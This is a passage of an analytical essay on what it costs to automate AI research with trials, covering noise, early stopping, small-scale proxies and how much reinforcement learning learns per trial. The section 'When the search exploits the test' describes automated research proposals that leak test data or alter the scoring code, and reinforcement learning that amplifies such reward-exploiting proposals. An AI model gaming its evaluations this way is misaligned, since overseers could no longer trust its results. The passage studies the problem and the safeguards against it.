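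Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on computation for research and development at $9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least 66% of it went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. That share doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

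Learning from the leading companies has not removed the cost of trial and error for MiniMax and Z.ai. Both can read what others publish and study how competing models behave, but Epoch AI points out that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs in 2024. That would have paid for about 330 trials of the 100-billion-parameter model above, or 1.7 billion trials of the small one. A laboratory that wants to try thousands of ideas has to test nearly all of them on models much smaller than its product.

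### Noise and repeated runs

The same design gets a slightly different score each time someone trains it, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. To find out whether a new design is better than the old one, a researcher has to train both several times and compare the averages. At the usual error rates, the number of runs of each design is about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the score from run to run and *δ* is the true gain. With this many runs, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and the two numbers in the bracket come from those error rates.)

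Detecting a gain as large as the noise takes 16 runs of each design. Detecting a gain half as large takes 64, and one a tenth as large takes 1,600. So if each improvement to a training program is half the size of the one before, it takes four times as many runs to confirm, and after five halvings it takes 1,024 times as many. The number of runs needed then grows exponentially with the number of improvements, even if researchers think of new ones as easily as ever.

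Noise also produces false winners. Among 1,000 designs that are no better than the baseline, about 25 will appear significantly better by luck. If only one design in 1,000 is a real improvement, a laboratory that tests them all and adopts whatever passes will mostly adopt useless changes. Retesting the 25 or so winners takes little work compared with the original 1,000 tests, so the problem is manageable if the laboratory does it.

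Researchers often skip the repetition. An essay by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners discusses a well-known warning by Peter Henderson and colleagues that results in deep reinforcement learning vary so much between runs that it can be hard to tell whether a reported improvement is meaningful. It also discusses Evan Miller of Anthropic, who recommends that anyone comparing language models report error bars and calculate beforehand how large a test they need. According to the essay, large teams often save computation by testing several changes in one training run, and then cannot tell which of them helped.

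Noise is a bigger problem for some measures than for others. Validation loss averages over many tokens and tends to vary little between runs. If a model answers half of a 400-question test correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Adding questions takes much less compute than adding training runs, but designs whose benefits show up only in these tests, such as changes to how a model reasons, are harder to judge than designs that lower the loss.

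### Halving the field and stopping early

Early results are the least compute-intensive way to predict how a training run will end. Successive halving uses them to test many designs at once. With 64 candidates, each first gets 1/64 of a full training run, which together takes as much compute as one full run. The better half then get 1/32 of a run each, which again adds up to one full run. The number of candidates keeps halving and the length of each run keeps doubling until the last candidate gets a full run. The seven rounds take the compute of about seven full runs, whereas testing all 64 candidates in full would take 64. If the survivors resume from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to four.

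With successive halving, doubling the number of candidates adds one round, so a million candidates would take about 21 full runs' worth of compute. Exponentially more trials would then need only linearly more compute, which would answer the objection if very short runs could rank the candidates reliably. But in the first round, each of the million candidates would get a millionth of a run. For the 100-billion-parameter model that is 10 million tokens, after which a network of that size has barely begun to learn, and the ranking would be close to random. If a run has to reach 1/64 of its full length before its results are useful, *n* candidates need at least *n*/64 full runs' worth of compute. Successive halving then reduces the total by a constant factor, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

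Early stopping has a similar limit. A program compares each run with earlier ones at the same point and ends those that are clearly behind. Suppose nine in ten candidates are bad, and this becomes obvious a tenth of the way through. The average trial then uses 19% of the compute of a full run. That figure can't fall below 10%, because every candidate has to get that far.

Both methods also throw away designs that start slowly but would finish well. A high learning rate, for example, often gives a worse loss than a low one until near the end of training, when the schedule lowers the rate.

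*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most separate trials by changing a single reinforcement learning run while it is in progress. AI agents supervise the run. Some watch for faults and stagnation, and others propose changes to the run's settings, reward or code. Testing each proposal in its own training run would take too many GPUs, so the agents first criticise one another's proposals, inspect the code and replay stored results on ordinary processors. The system then applies an approved change directly or restarts from a saved copy of the model. When a model with 4 billion weights was trained this way, 131 initial candidates led to 20 changes.

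All 20 refined the existing recipe. The system used none of the three candidates that would have redesigned the learning rule. Tang and colleagues conclude that the hard part for self-improving AI is inventing fundamental methods that are worth an expensive test. Their procedure also leaves the effect of each change less certain. It compares the run only with itself a little earlier, so an improvement might have come from the further training alone.

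### Extrapolating from small runs

Instead of cutting a full run short, researchers can train a design at several small sizes and extrapolate to the large one. Loss usually falls with computation along a power law,

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes, and *A* and *α* depend on the design. Three runs with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the full computation cost about 1.1% of a full run together. They show how quickly the design improves with size as well as how good it is at each size. A design that trails at all three sizes but has the steeper curve may be ahead at full scale.

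The prediction is very sensitive to the slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent *α* of 0.093 for small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. If a researcher misestimates such an exponent by 0.01 and extrapolates across a factor of 100,000 in computation, the prediction for the removable part of the loss is off by about 12%. Because the curve is so flat, that error is equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 in computation, which is larger than the gain from most new designs.

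Something like this happened to the whole field. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models and recommended using most of any extra computation to add parameters and the rest to add data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues report that later studies traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his models, parameters he left out of the count, and a warm-up phase of fixed length. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan tested. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at the scale of 2023, the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computation as the newer one, but they do not know which companies followed it.

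### What an imperfect test does to the number of trials

The less closely a proxy test tracks the true quality of designs, the higher a design must score on it before a laboratory can expect a given true gain. Suppose that true quality and proxy scores are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the mean. A design with a proxy score of *s* then has an expected true quality of *ρ* × *s*. If *ρ* is 0.5, the expected true quality is half the proxy score, so a laboratory needs a design with a proxy score of 6 to expect a true gain of 3.

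With a perfect test, a gain of 3 takes about 740 candidates. With a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5, the same gain requires a proxy score of 6, which turns up about once in a billion candidates. That gain takes about 110,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.7 and about 2,300 at 0.9. The number of trials grows roughly as *e* to the power *z*²/2 with a perfect test, where *z* is the gain sought, and as *e* to the power *z*²/(2*ρ*²) with a proxy, where *ρ* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes the exponent four times as large.

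Whether the cheap test still saves money depends on how large a gain the laboratory wants. The table uses the two models from the beginning of this section, which cost $2.70 and $13.5 million per trial. It assumes that the full-size test is perfect and that the small test has a correlation of 0.5 with it.

| True gain sought | Full-size trials | Cost | Small trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | $590 million | 32,000 | $85,000 |
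| 3 | 740 | $10 billion | 1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | 32,000 | $430 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | $4,300 trillion |

For a gain of two standard deviations, the small test is thousands of times cheaper overall. It loses nearly all of that advantage at three standard deviations, even though each trial still costs five million times less, and it is unworkable at four.

A laboratory can spend much less by using small trials only to choose which designs to test at full size. Designs with a proxy score of 4 have an expected true gain of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about one in eight reaches 3. Finding eight designs that score 4 takes about 250,000 small trials, which cost less than $1 million in total. Testing those eight at full size costs $108 million. The laboratory can expect to find a gain of 3 for about $110 million, compared with $10 billion using only full-size trials and $2.7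 billion using only small ones.

Filtering also slows the growth in cost. If the laboratory runs full tests only on designs with proxy scores of 5 or more, a gain of 4 costs about $550 million and a gain of 5 costs about $12 billion. The step up to 4 multiplies the bill by about 5 and the step up to 5 by about 20, compared with 43 and 110 for full-size trials alone. The cost still rises faster than exponentially, but the laboratory can reach a larger gain before it runs out of money.

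The remedy for a poor correlation between the small test and the full one depends on its cause. If the cause is only noise in the small test, repeating the test helps. Nine runs of each candidate would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.87, and a gain of 3 would then take about 3,800 candidates, or 34,000 small runs instead of a billion. If the cause is that designs really do behave differently at small scale, repetition measures small-scale performance more precisely but doesn't make it a better predictor of full-scale performance.

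### Whether small gains survive at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in the history of language models. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model then needed.

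Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before transformers, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Changes that help individually thus partly duplicate one another, so testing improvements separately and combining the results can overstate the total gain. Even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), the total was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

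The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about what a typical notable model of 2023 used, gives a factor of about 350 for switching from the LSTM to an early form of transformer. In total, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain, and this switch and Chinchilla scaling together make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

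The figure of 350 is much less certain than the measurements. It comes from extending curves from tiny models by several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change it a lot. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large sizes than transformers, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the advantage grows within the measured range, and that finding does not depend on the extrapolation.

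These results partly support using small tests. The refinements that researchers made to the transformer after 2017 gave about the same proportional gain at every size tested, so a small test is a good guide to the gain from changes of this kind. A small test would also have identified the transformer as a large improvement, though it would have greatly underestimated the gain. It would have missed the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, which makes no visible difference at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs harm small models but help large ones. Researchers who relied on small tests would discard these designs, and nobody knows how many exist.

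The estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) are more encouraging. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation it took to develop each one. Half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100 GPUs. But among innovations that needed significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year.

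The two studies are compatible because Barnett counts each innovation once, while Gundlach and colleagues weight innovations by their effect. A laboratory might discover half of its improvements on a handful of GPUs and still get most of its progress from a few improvements whose benefits appear only at scale. Barnett's list also includes only ideas that somebody found, and researchers with small budgets naturally find ideas that work in small tests.

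### Learning how the best settings change with size

When small and large tests disagree in a regular way, a researcher can learn the pattern and correct for it. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (*AutoLLMResearch*, 2026) trained language models to do this when choosing settings for other language models. The tasks were to choose an architecture, the learning rate and batch size for training, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mix of data.

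The researchers first assembled a table of results from more than a million GPU-hours of training runs. When the agent proposed a combination of settings, a program looked up the result within seconds. The agent could therefore make thousands of proposals during reinforcement learning without a new training run for each, but it could only choose combinations already in the table. During training, it saw the best settings from the runs that used the least compute and had to choose settings for somewhat larger ones. The final test used still larger runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion tokens, and allowed between one and five trials.

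Guo and colleagues score the result by regret, which is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. The untrained agent, a model with 4 billion weights, had an average regret of 0.247. Imitating successful attempts reduced it to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and the two together to 0.035. On the tasks where the best region of settings moved with scale, the trained agent did better than copying the best settings from runs that used less compute, so it had learned something about how the best settings change.

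One of their examples shows both the benefit and its limits. In the smaller runs, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The test model had 536 million parameters and ten times as much data. The untrained agent picked the highest rate available, 0.0055. The trained agent reasoned that larger models need lower rates and that longer training needs slightly higher ones. It chose 0.00195 and got a result 0.67% better. Its argument was not quite sound, because it placed the right rate between the two known values even though the new model was larger than both earlier ones.

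Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than starting afresh on each task, if a laboratory spread the initial computation over 30 tasks. They had fewer than 30 tasks and extrapolated from the average. The jump from small to large runs was also modest, with the data in the learning-rate example growing only tenfold. A leading laboratory that tests ideas on models of 100 million parameters has to apply the results to runs that use millions of times more computation.

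### When the search exploits the test

Designs can exploit some errors in the proxy test, which the calculation with correlated scores doesn't account for. A reward based on a 25-minute run, like the one Si and colleagues used, favours designs that learn quickly at first, whether or not they would keep improving over several weeks. A proposal might also leak the test data into the training data, or change the code that computes the score.

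A rare bug that hardly matters in a small search can ruin a large one, because stricter selection makes it more likely that the best score comes from the bug. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds ten standard deviations to its score. In the filtering example, 250,000 small trials would produce about 25 of these false winners along with the eight genuine candidates, so the laboratory would have to test 33 designs at full size and pay about $450 million instead of $110 million. A search through a billion candidates for a score of 6 would produce about 100,000 false winners and only one genuine one.

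Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes which designs the policy proposes. In a blind search, the share of proposals that trigger the bug stays at one in 10,000. In reinforcement learning, a proposal that triggers the bug gets a high reward, and the training process can't detect that the reward is undeserved. Similar proposals become more likely and produce more high rewards, until most proposals trigger the bug.

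Designers of such systems try to block the exploits they can foresee. Guo and colleagues give the worst possible reward to an agent that repeats a configuration or proposes an invalid one, and they score all of its proposals in an episode instead of only the best, so that a single lucky guess earns little reward. Tang and colleagues let their agents change the reward used in training but not the evaluation that judges the result. Occasional full-size tests are a more general safeguard because they expose any flaw that exists only in the small test. But they also take the most compute, so using them gives up some of the savings from the proxy.

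### Reed's argument about what research can measure

Even a full-size test measures only what someone thought to measure. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI systems that automate AI research inside a data centre will therefore get better at passing evaluations without getting better at most things people care about. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

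Reed thinks that AI models become good at what they practise. For most work, he argues, companies have no record of people doing it, only text about it. A model can learn to write well about a board game from strategy guides and still play badly. Learning more efficiently would not help where the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation would not help either, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated negotiation or election resembled a real one. In Reed's view, some of the information doesn't exist until real customers and competitors respond. Progress outside programming would then have to wait for companies to use AI widely and share the results.

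He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, as evidence that scores can drift from usefulness. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. The score is an imperfect proxy, but it still carries a good deal of information, since maintainers would accept about half of the solutions that pass. How much the gap matters depends on how hard the search selects for the score.

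Reed makes an exception for programming, and much of AI research has the same advantage. When a new architecture reaches a given loss with half the computation, researchers can confirm the saving without customers. So his argument gives little evidence that automated research would fail to make training more efficient. It is stronger against the claim that efficient training would lead to competence at everything else, and it also applies to parts of AI research itself. Gundlach and colleagues note that datasets are hard to compare by their loss, because the loss depends on the text in question. Finding out which dataset produces the more useful model requires a measure of usefulness.

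There are two reasons to doubt the stronger version of the claim. First, training on web text has given models many abilities that nobody tested for, so improvement on a narrow measure can spread to other abilities. Reed accepts this for earlier models but sees no good evidence that reinforcement learning generalises similarly. He describes his claim about missing data as partly a guess. Second, the companies automating research are not isolated like the data centre. Anthropic, for example, had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its customers' use of its models shows where those models fail.

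But feedback of that kind is slow. Testing whether a model can negotiate contracts or manage a business takes as long as the negotiation or the financial year, however many GPUs the laboratory owns. If Reed is right that no proxy is good enough for such skills, evaluating them takes months, and neither smaller models nor early stopping can shorten that.

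## What reinforcement learning gets from each trial

Premise 1 of the objection is that an AI researcher learns everything beyond its starting model from scored trials. Premise 4 is that training by reward only moves the trial and error into the outer loop. How serious this is depends on how much the policy can learn from one trial and how many later problems can benefit from the same training.

### The policy gradient

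Call the task *x*, one complete attempt at it *y*, and the reward *r*. In AI research, *y* is everything the model writes while it thinks about a design and proposes it. A policy with weights *θ* produces each possible attempt with some probability *π*(*y* | *x*), and the aim of training is to raise the average reward, *J*. The direction in which to move the weights is the gradient

∇*J* = E[*r* × ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*)],

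where E stands for the average over the policy's own attempts. The term ∇log *π* is the direction that makes a particular attempt more probable. The training program pushes the weights in that direction, in proportion to the attempt's reward.

The program works without an explanation of why a design scored well, so the reward can come from an experiment that no formula describes. But a design affects the average only if the policy proposes it.

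In practice, one attempt changes the weights by

Δ*θ* = *η* × (*r* − *b*) × ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *η* sets the size of the step and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier, whether or not it contributed to the result.

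Researchers usually apply this idea to language models through either PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO, according to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). With *r̄* for the mean reward of a group of attempts and *s* for its standard deviation, GRPO gives attempt *i* the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/*s*.

Both methods also limit how much one update can change the probability of a token.

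A policy with a single weight shows why a poor starting point slows learning. Suppose the weight determines, through a logistic function, the probability *p* of proposing a good design, which gets a reward of 1, instead of a bad one, which gets 0. The average update to the weight is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half the proposals are good and about 0.001 when one in a thousand is, so the weight initially changes about 250 times more slowly in the second case.

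### Groups in which every attempt fails

If an attempt succeeds once in a thousand times and the policy makes attempts in groups of 64, the chance that a whole group fails is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy learns nothing from a group that fails entirely. On average, one group in 16 contains a success, so the first useful update comes after roughly a thousand trials, which matches the 1/*p* rule for blind search.

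A group with a single success has the opposite problem. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes how these rare, large advantages change the policy abruptly. The update raises the probability of everything in the successful attempt, including the parts that didn't contribute to its success. The policy needs several more successes to distinguish the useful parts from the rest.

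Information theory gives a limit on what each attempt can teach. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is 0.5.

| Success rate | Groups of 64 without a success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
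|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | almost none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

Most of this information comes from the rare successes. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a single positive example can carry log₂(1/*p*) bits, or about 10 bits when the success rate *p* is one in a thousand. Each failure at that rate carries only 0.0014 bits, because failure was already almost certain.

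Patel compares this with supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answer and the policy gets all 10 bits from one example. The comparison is fair for mathematics problems with known solutions. But nobody can supply the answer to an open research question, so the laboratory must either run the thousand trials or find more informative feedback.

### Validation loss as a graded reward

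Feedback in AI research is often more informative, because a trial usually ends in a validation loss instead of a pass or a fail. If all 64 designs in a group are worse than the baseline, the model can still learn from them, because their losses differ and the update can favour the least bad.

How many bits a loss carries depends on noise. If the true quality of the proposals has a standard deviation of *S*, the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, and both follow bell curves, a score carries

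½ log₂(1 + *S*²/*σ*²)

bits. That is 3.3 bits when the proposals differ by ten times the noise, half a bit when they differ by as much as the noise, and 0.007 bits when they differ by a tenth of it. Early in a project, when proposals range from broken to good, the loss tells the policy a lot. Once all the proposals are competent and differ only slightly, a graded reward may carry less information than a pass-or-fail result does at a success rate of one in a thousand.

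GRPO makes this later stage harder. If 64 designs are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales those differences up to the usual size and makes the update as large as one based on real differences. A graded reward also helps only if getting closer to success raises the score, and in a combination lock there is no signal until the last step.

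### Ord's estimate of bits per token

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, then immediately sees the actual token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each supplies about 3 bits for most of the training. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 had 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and learned from about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

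In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information per episode. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition in its first version and 23,000 in its next. At those lengths, the reward supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI agents, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that each attempt used about a million output tokens. By that estimate, training on tasks this long would supply less than one bit per million tokens, on the order of a millionth of what pretraining supplies for the same computation.

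AI research looks even worse by this measure, because running an experiment can take more computation than the agent uses to write. The small test run in the previous section takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations and returns a few bits at most. The same computation could train a researcher model with 30 billion parameters on 6.7 million tokens of text, which would supply about 20 million bits at Ord's rate.

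Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could supply more than one bit per episode, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The bits also differ in value, since whether a task succeeded always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters.

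Reinforcement learning had clearly worked by the time he wrote, so his best guess is that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns but has little effect on how well it masters the tasks it trains on.

### Few bits, aimed at the task

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. The post argues that this is possible because every bit of reward is about success at the task, whereas most of the information from pretraining is about predicting particular words.

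As evidence, the post claims that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than the policy gradient, even though imitation provides far more bits of information. But results are mixed, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites studies in which simple methods of this kind were competitive with reinforcement learning.

The post accepts the rest of Ord's calculation. Rewards supply so few bits that reinforcement learning can only make changes that take few bits to specify. It therefore needs a strong pretrained model to start from, and could not teach a model language from scratch. For harder tasks, companies add "mid-training" on text that resembles the behaviour they want, partly so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful.

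For AI research, this means the published literature supplies most of the information, and the trials only adjust what the model learned from it. The outer loop therefore needs far fewer trials than it would if the model had to learn research from scratch. It also suggests that rewards will help most with designs close to published ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* calls exploration "strikingly far from solved" and argues that current language models have avoided the problem because pretraining covers so much.

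### What the logs add

A trial in AI research produces much more information than a score. The loss curve may show that training became unstable after a particular step, and an error message may identify the faulty line. An agent that runs several experiments in one episode can use these records to change its next design. In the earlier example of six design choices, an agent that can tell from the logs which choices are wrong needs at most 60 trials instead of a million.

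The policy gradient makes the behaviour of well-rewarded episodes more likely, which can include checking the loss curve before changing the learning rate, but it doesn't copy the contents of the logs into the weights. To store the findings there too, a laboratory could also train the model to predict the saved records, which would supply bits of information for every token. Premise 1 still holds in that the model needs real trials, but the reward would no longer limit how much it can learn from each one.

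*bits per sample* draws a comparison with an entrepreneur whose company failed. She learned very little from the failure itself and a great deal from what she saw along the way. Patel doesn't think anyone has found the machine equivalent of learning along the way yet.

### How the gains scale with computation

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses OpenAI's charts to measure how much models improve with more reinforcement learning. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think a hundred times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by training alone requires about 10,000 times as much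 training computation.

Each tenfold increase in computation thus adds about 15 percentage points, so the outer loop itself needs exponentially more computation for steady gains, the kind of growth that premise 3 describes. Pretraining does too. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computation, and companies could still afford it for years. Whether they can afford such growth depends on the size of the multiplier. Combining these slopes with other researchers' estimates, Ord calculates that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation for a gain as large as one GPT generation.

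Ord argues that reinforcement learning had so far brought gains for little extra computation because it started from almost nothing. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total used in training. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord expected the other leading companies to have about one more tenfold increase before further gains required much more total computation.

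The estimate of a million is unreliable because it multiplies rules of thumb from different systems and tests, and because a percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100. The shortage of bits also can't explain the slope by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, every gain would take 10,000 times more computation, but the multiple of computation needed for a further gain would not change.

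Episodes that get longer during training can explain part of the slope. The length of DeepSeek-R1's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Under that pattern, total computation grows with the square of the number of episodes, so a hundred times the computation allows only ten times as many episodes. An AI researcher that ran longer and longer experiments would face the same effect.

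Three months later, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the firm SemiAnalysis, that more reinforcement learning was still producing major gains. Their report is compatible with Ord's, since he also expected another round of gains.

Laboratories can at least find out early whether more training is worth paying for. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a commentary on a study of the same name, explains how to use small runs to predict the level of performance at which a training recipe will stop improving. Most of the evidence for this method comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and a single set of mathematics problems.

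### Can training find what the starting model could not?

If rewards only make a model's existing ideas more frequent, an automated AI researcher can never get far beyond its pretraining. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

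The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with a model of 32 billion parameters, the original solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in another test. The original model had given at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

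*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the interpretation. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.) It tracked individual problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and a noticeable share became solvable during training. The model stopped solving other problems at the same time, which hid the gain in the average. When the experimenters restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model's pass@256 exceeded the original model's on difficult tests.

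Other studies suggest that the useful changes are small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write its own answers but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The untrained model solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems at the first attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

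These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes a few targeted changes. But an early token can redirect everything after it, so changing a few tokens can still change the reasoning substantially. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that training changed their final outputs without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this family make no progress if the starting model can't produce any correct answer. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up within a feasible number of attempts. The survey describes a tentative consensus that training mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do,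 and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

Training on easier tasks first is the most promising way to bring harder ones within the model's reach. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each right 25% of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If it can practise each step separately until it succeeds 90% of the time, its success rate on the whole task rises to 59%, without it first having to find a complete solution by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning it could not produce before.

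*Composition-RL* (2026) tested this by joining mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger versions and find kinds of solution they had not practised, though some structures remained difficult.

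Even sharpening alone can save a lot of money in AI research. A mathematics checker can test a thousand answers for almost nothing, so the order in which they are tested matters little. In AI research, if each attempt costs $2.70 and a policy's success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in two, the average cost of a success falls from $2,700 to $5.40. With full-size tests at $13.5 million each, the average falls from $13.5 billion to $27 million. But each success still takes at least one trial, and sharpening doesn't help with designs that the policy almost never proposes.

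### Spreading the cost over later problems

Simple arithmetic can test Premise 4. Suppose that training an AI researcher takes 100,000 trials, and that it then needs 100 trials for each new problem where an untrained search needs 1,000. Each problem saves 900 trials, so after 112 problems the researcher has saved more than its training used, if every trial takes the same resources. Including training, the average is 200 trials per problem after 1,000 problems and 110 after 10,000.

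The outer loop therefore increases the total number of trials if a laboratory has only a few problems to solve, and saves most of them if it has thousands. The number of trials still grows exponentially, because a policy that always saves 90% of them only makes the constant *N*₀ smaller.

Training trials may be much cheaper than real ones. At $2.70 each, 100,000 training trials cost $270,000, so avoiding a single full-size trial of $13.5 million would repay the training 50 times over. Savings this large depend on the skill transferring from cheap training tasks to expensive real ones and staying valid as the field changes.

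Evidence on transfer is mixed. Guo and colleagues' trained agent did well on runs moderately larger than those it had trained on, and *Composition-RL* found transfer to longer problems of the same type. But Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, practice at one game usually made it harder to learn another. In *bits per sample*, Patel worries that rewards favour quickly matching a type of problem to a familiar method over the more general habit of stepping back to think. Quick matching turns up more often in early attempts, so it earns more reward and crowds out the general habit.

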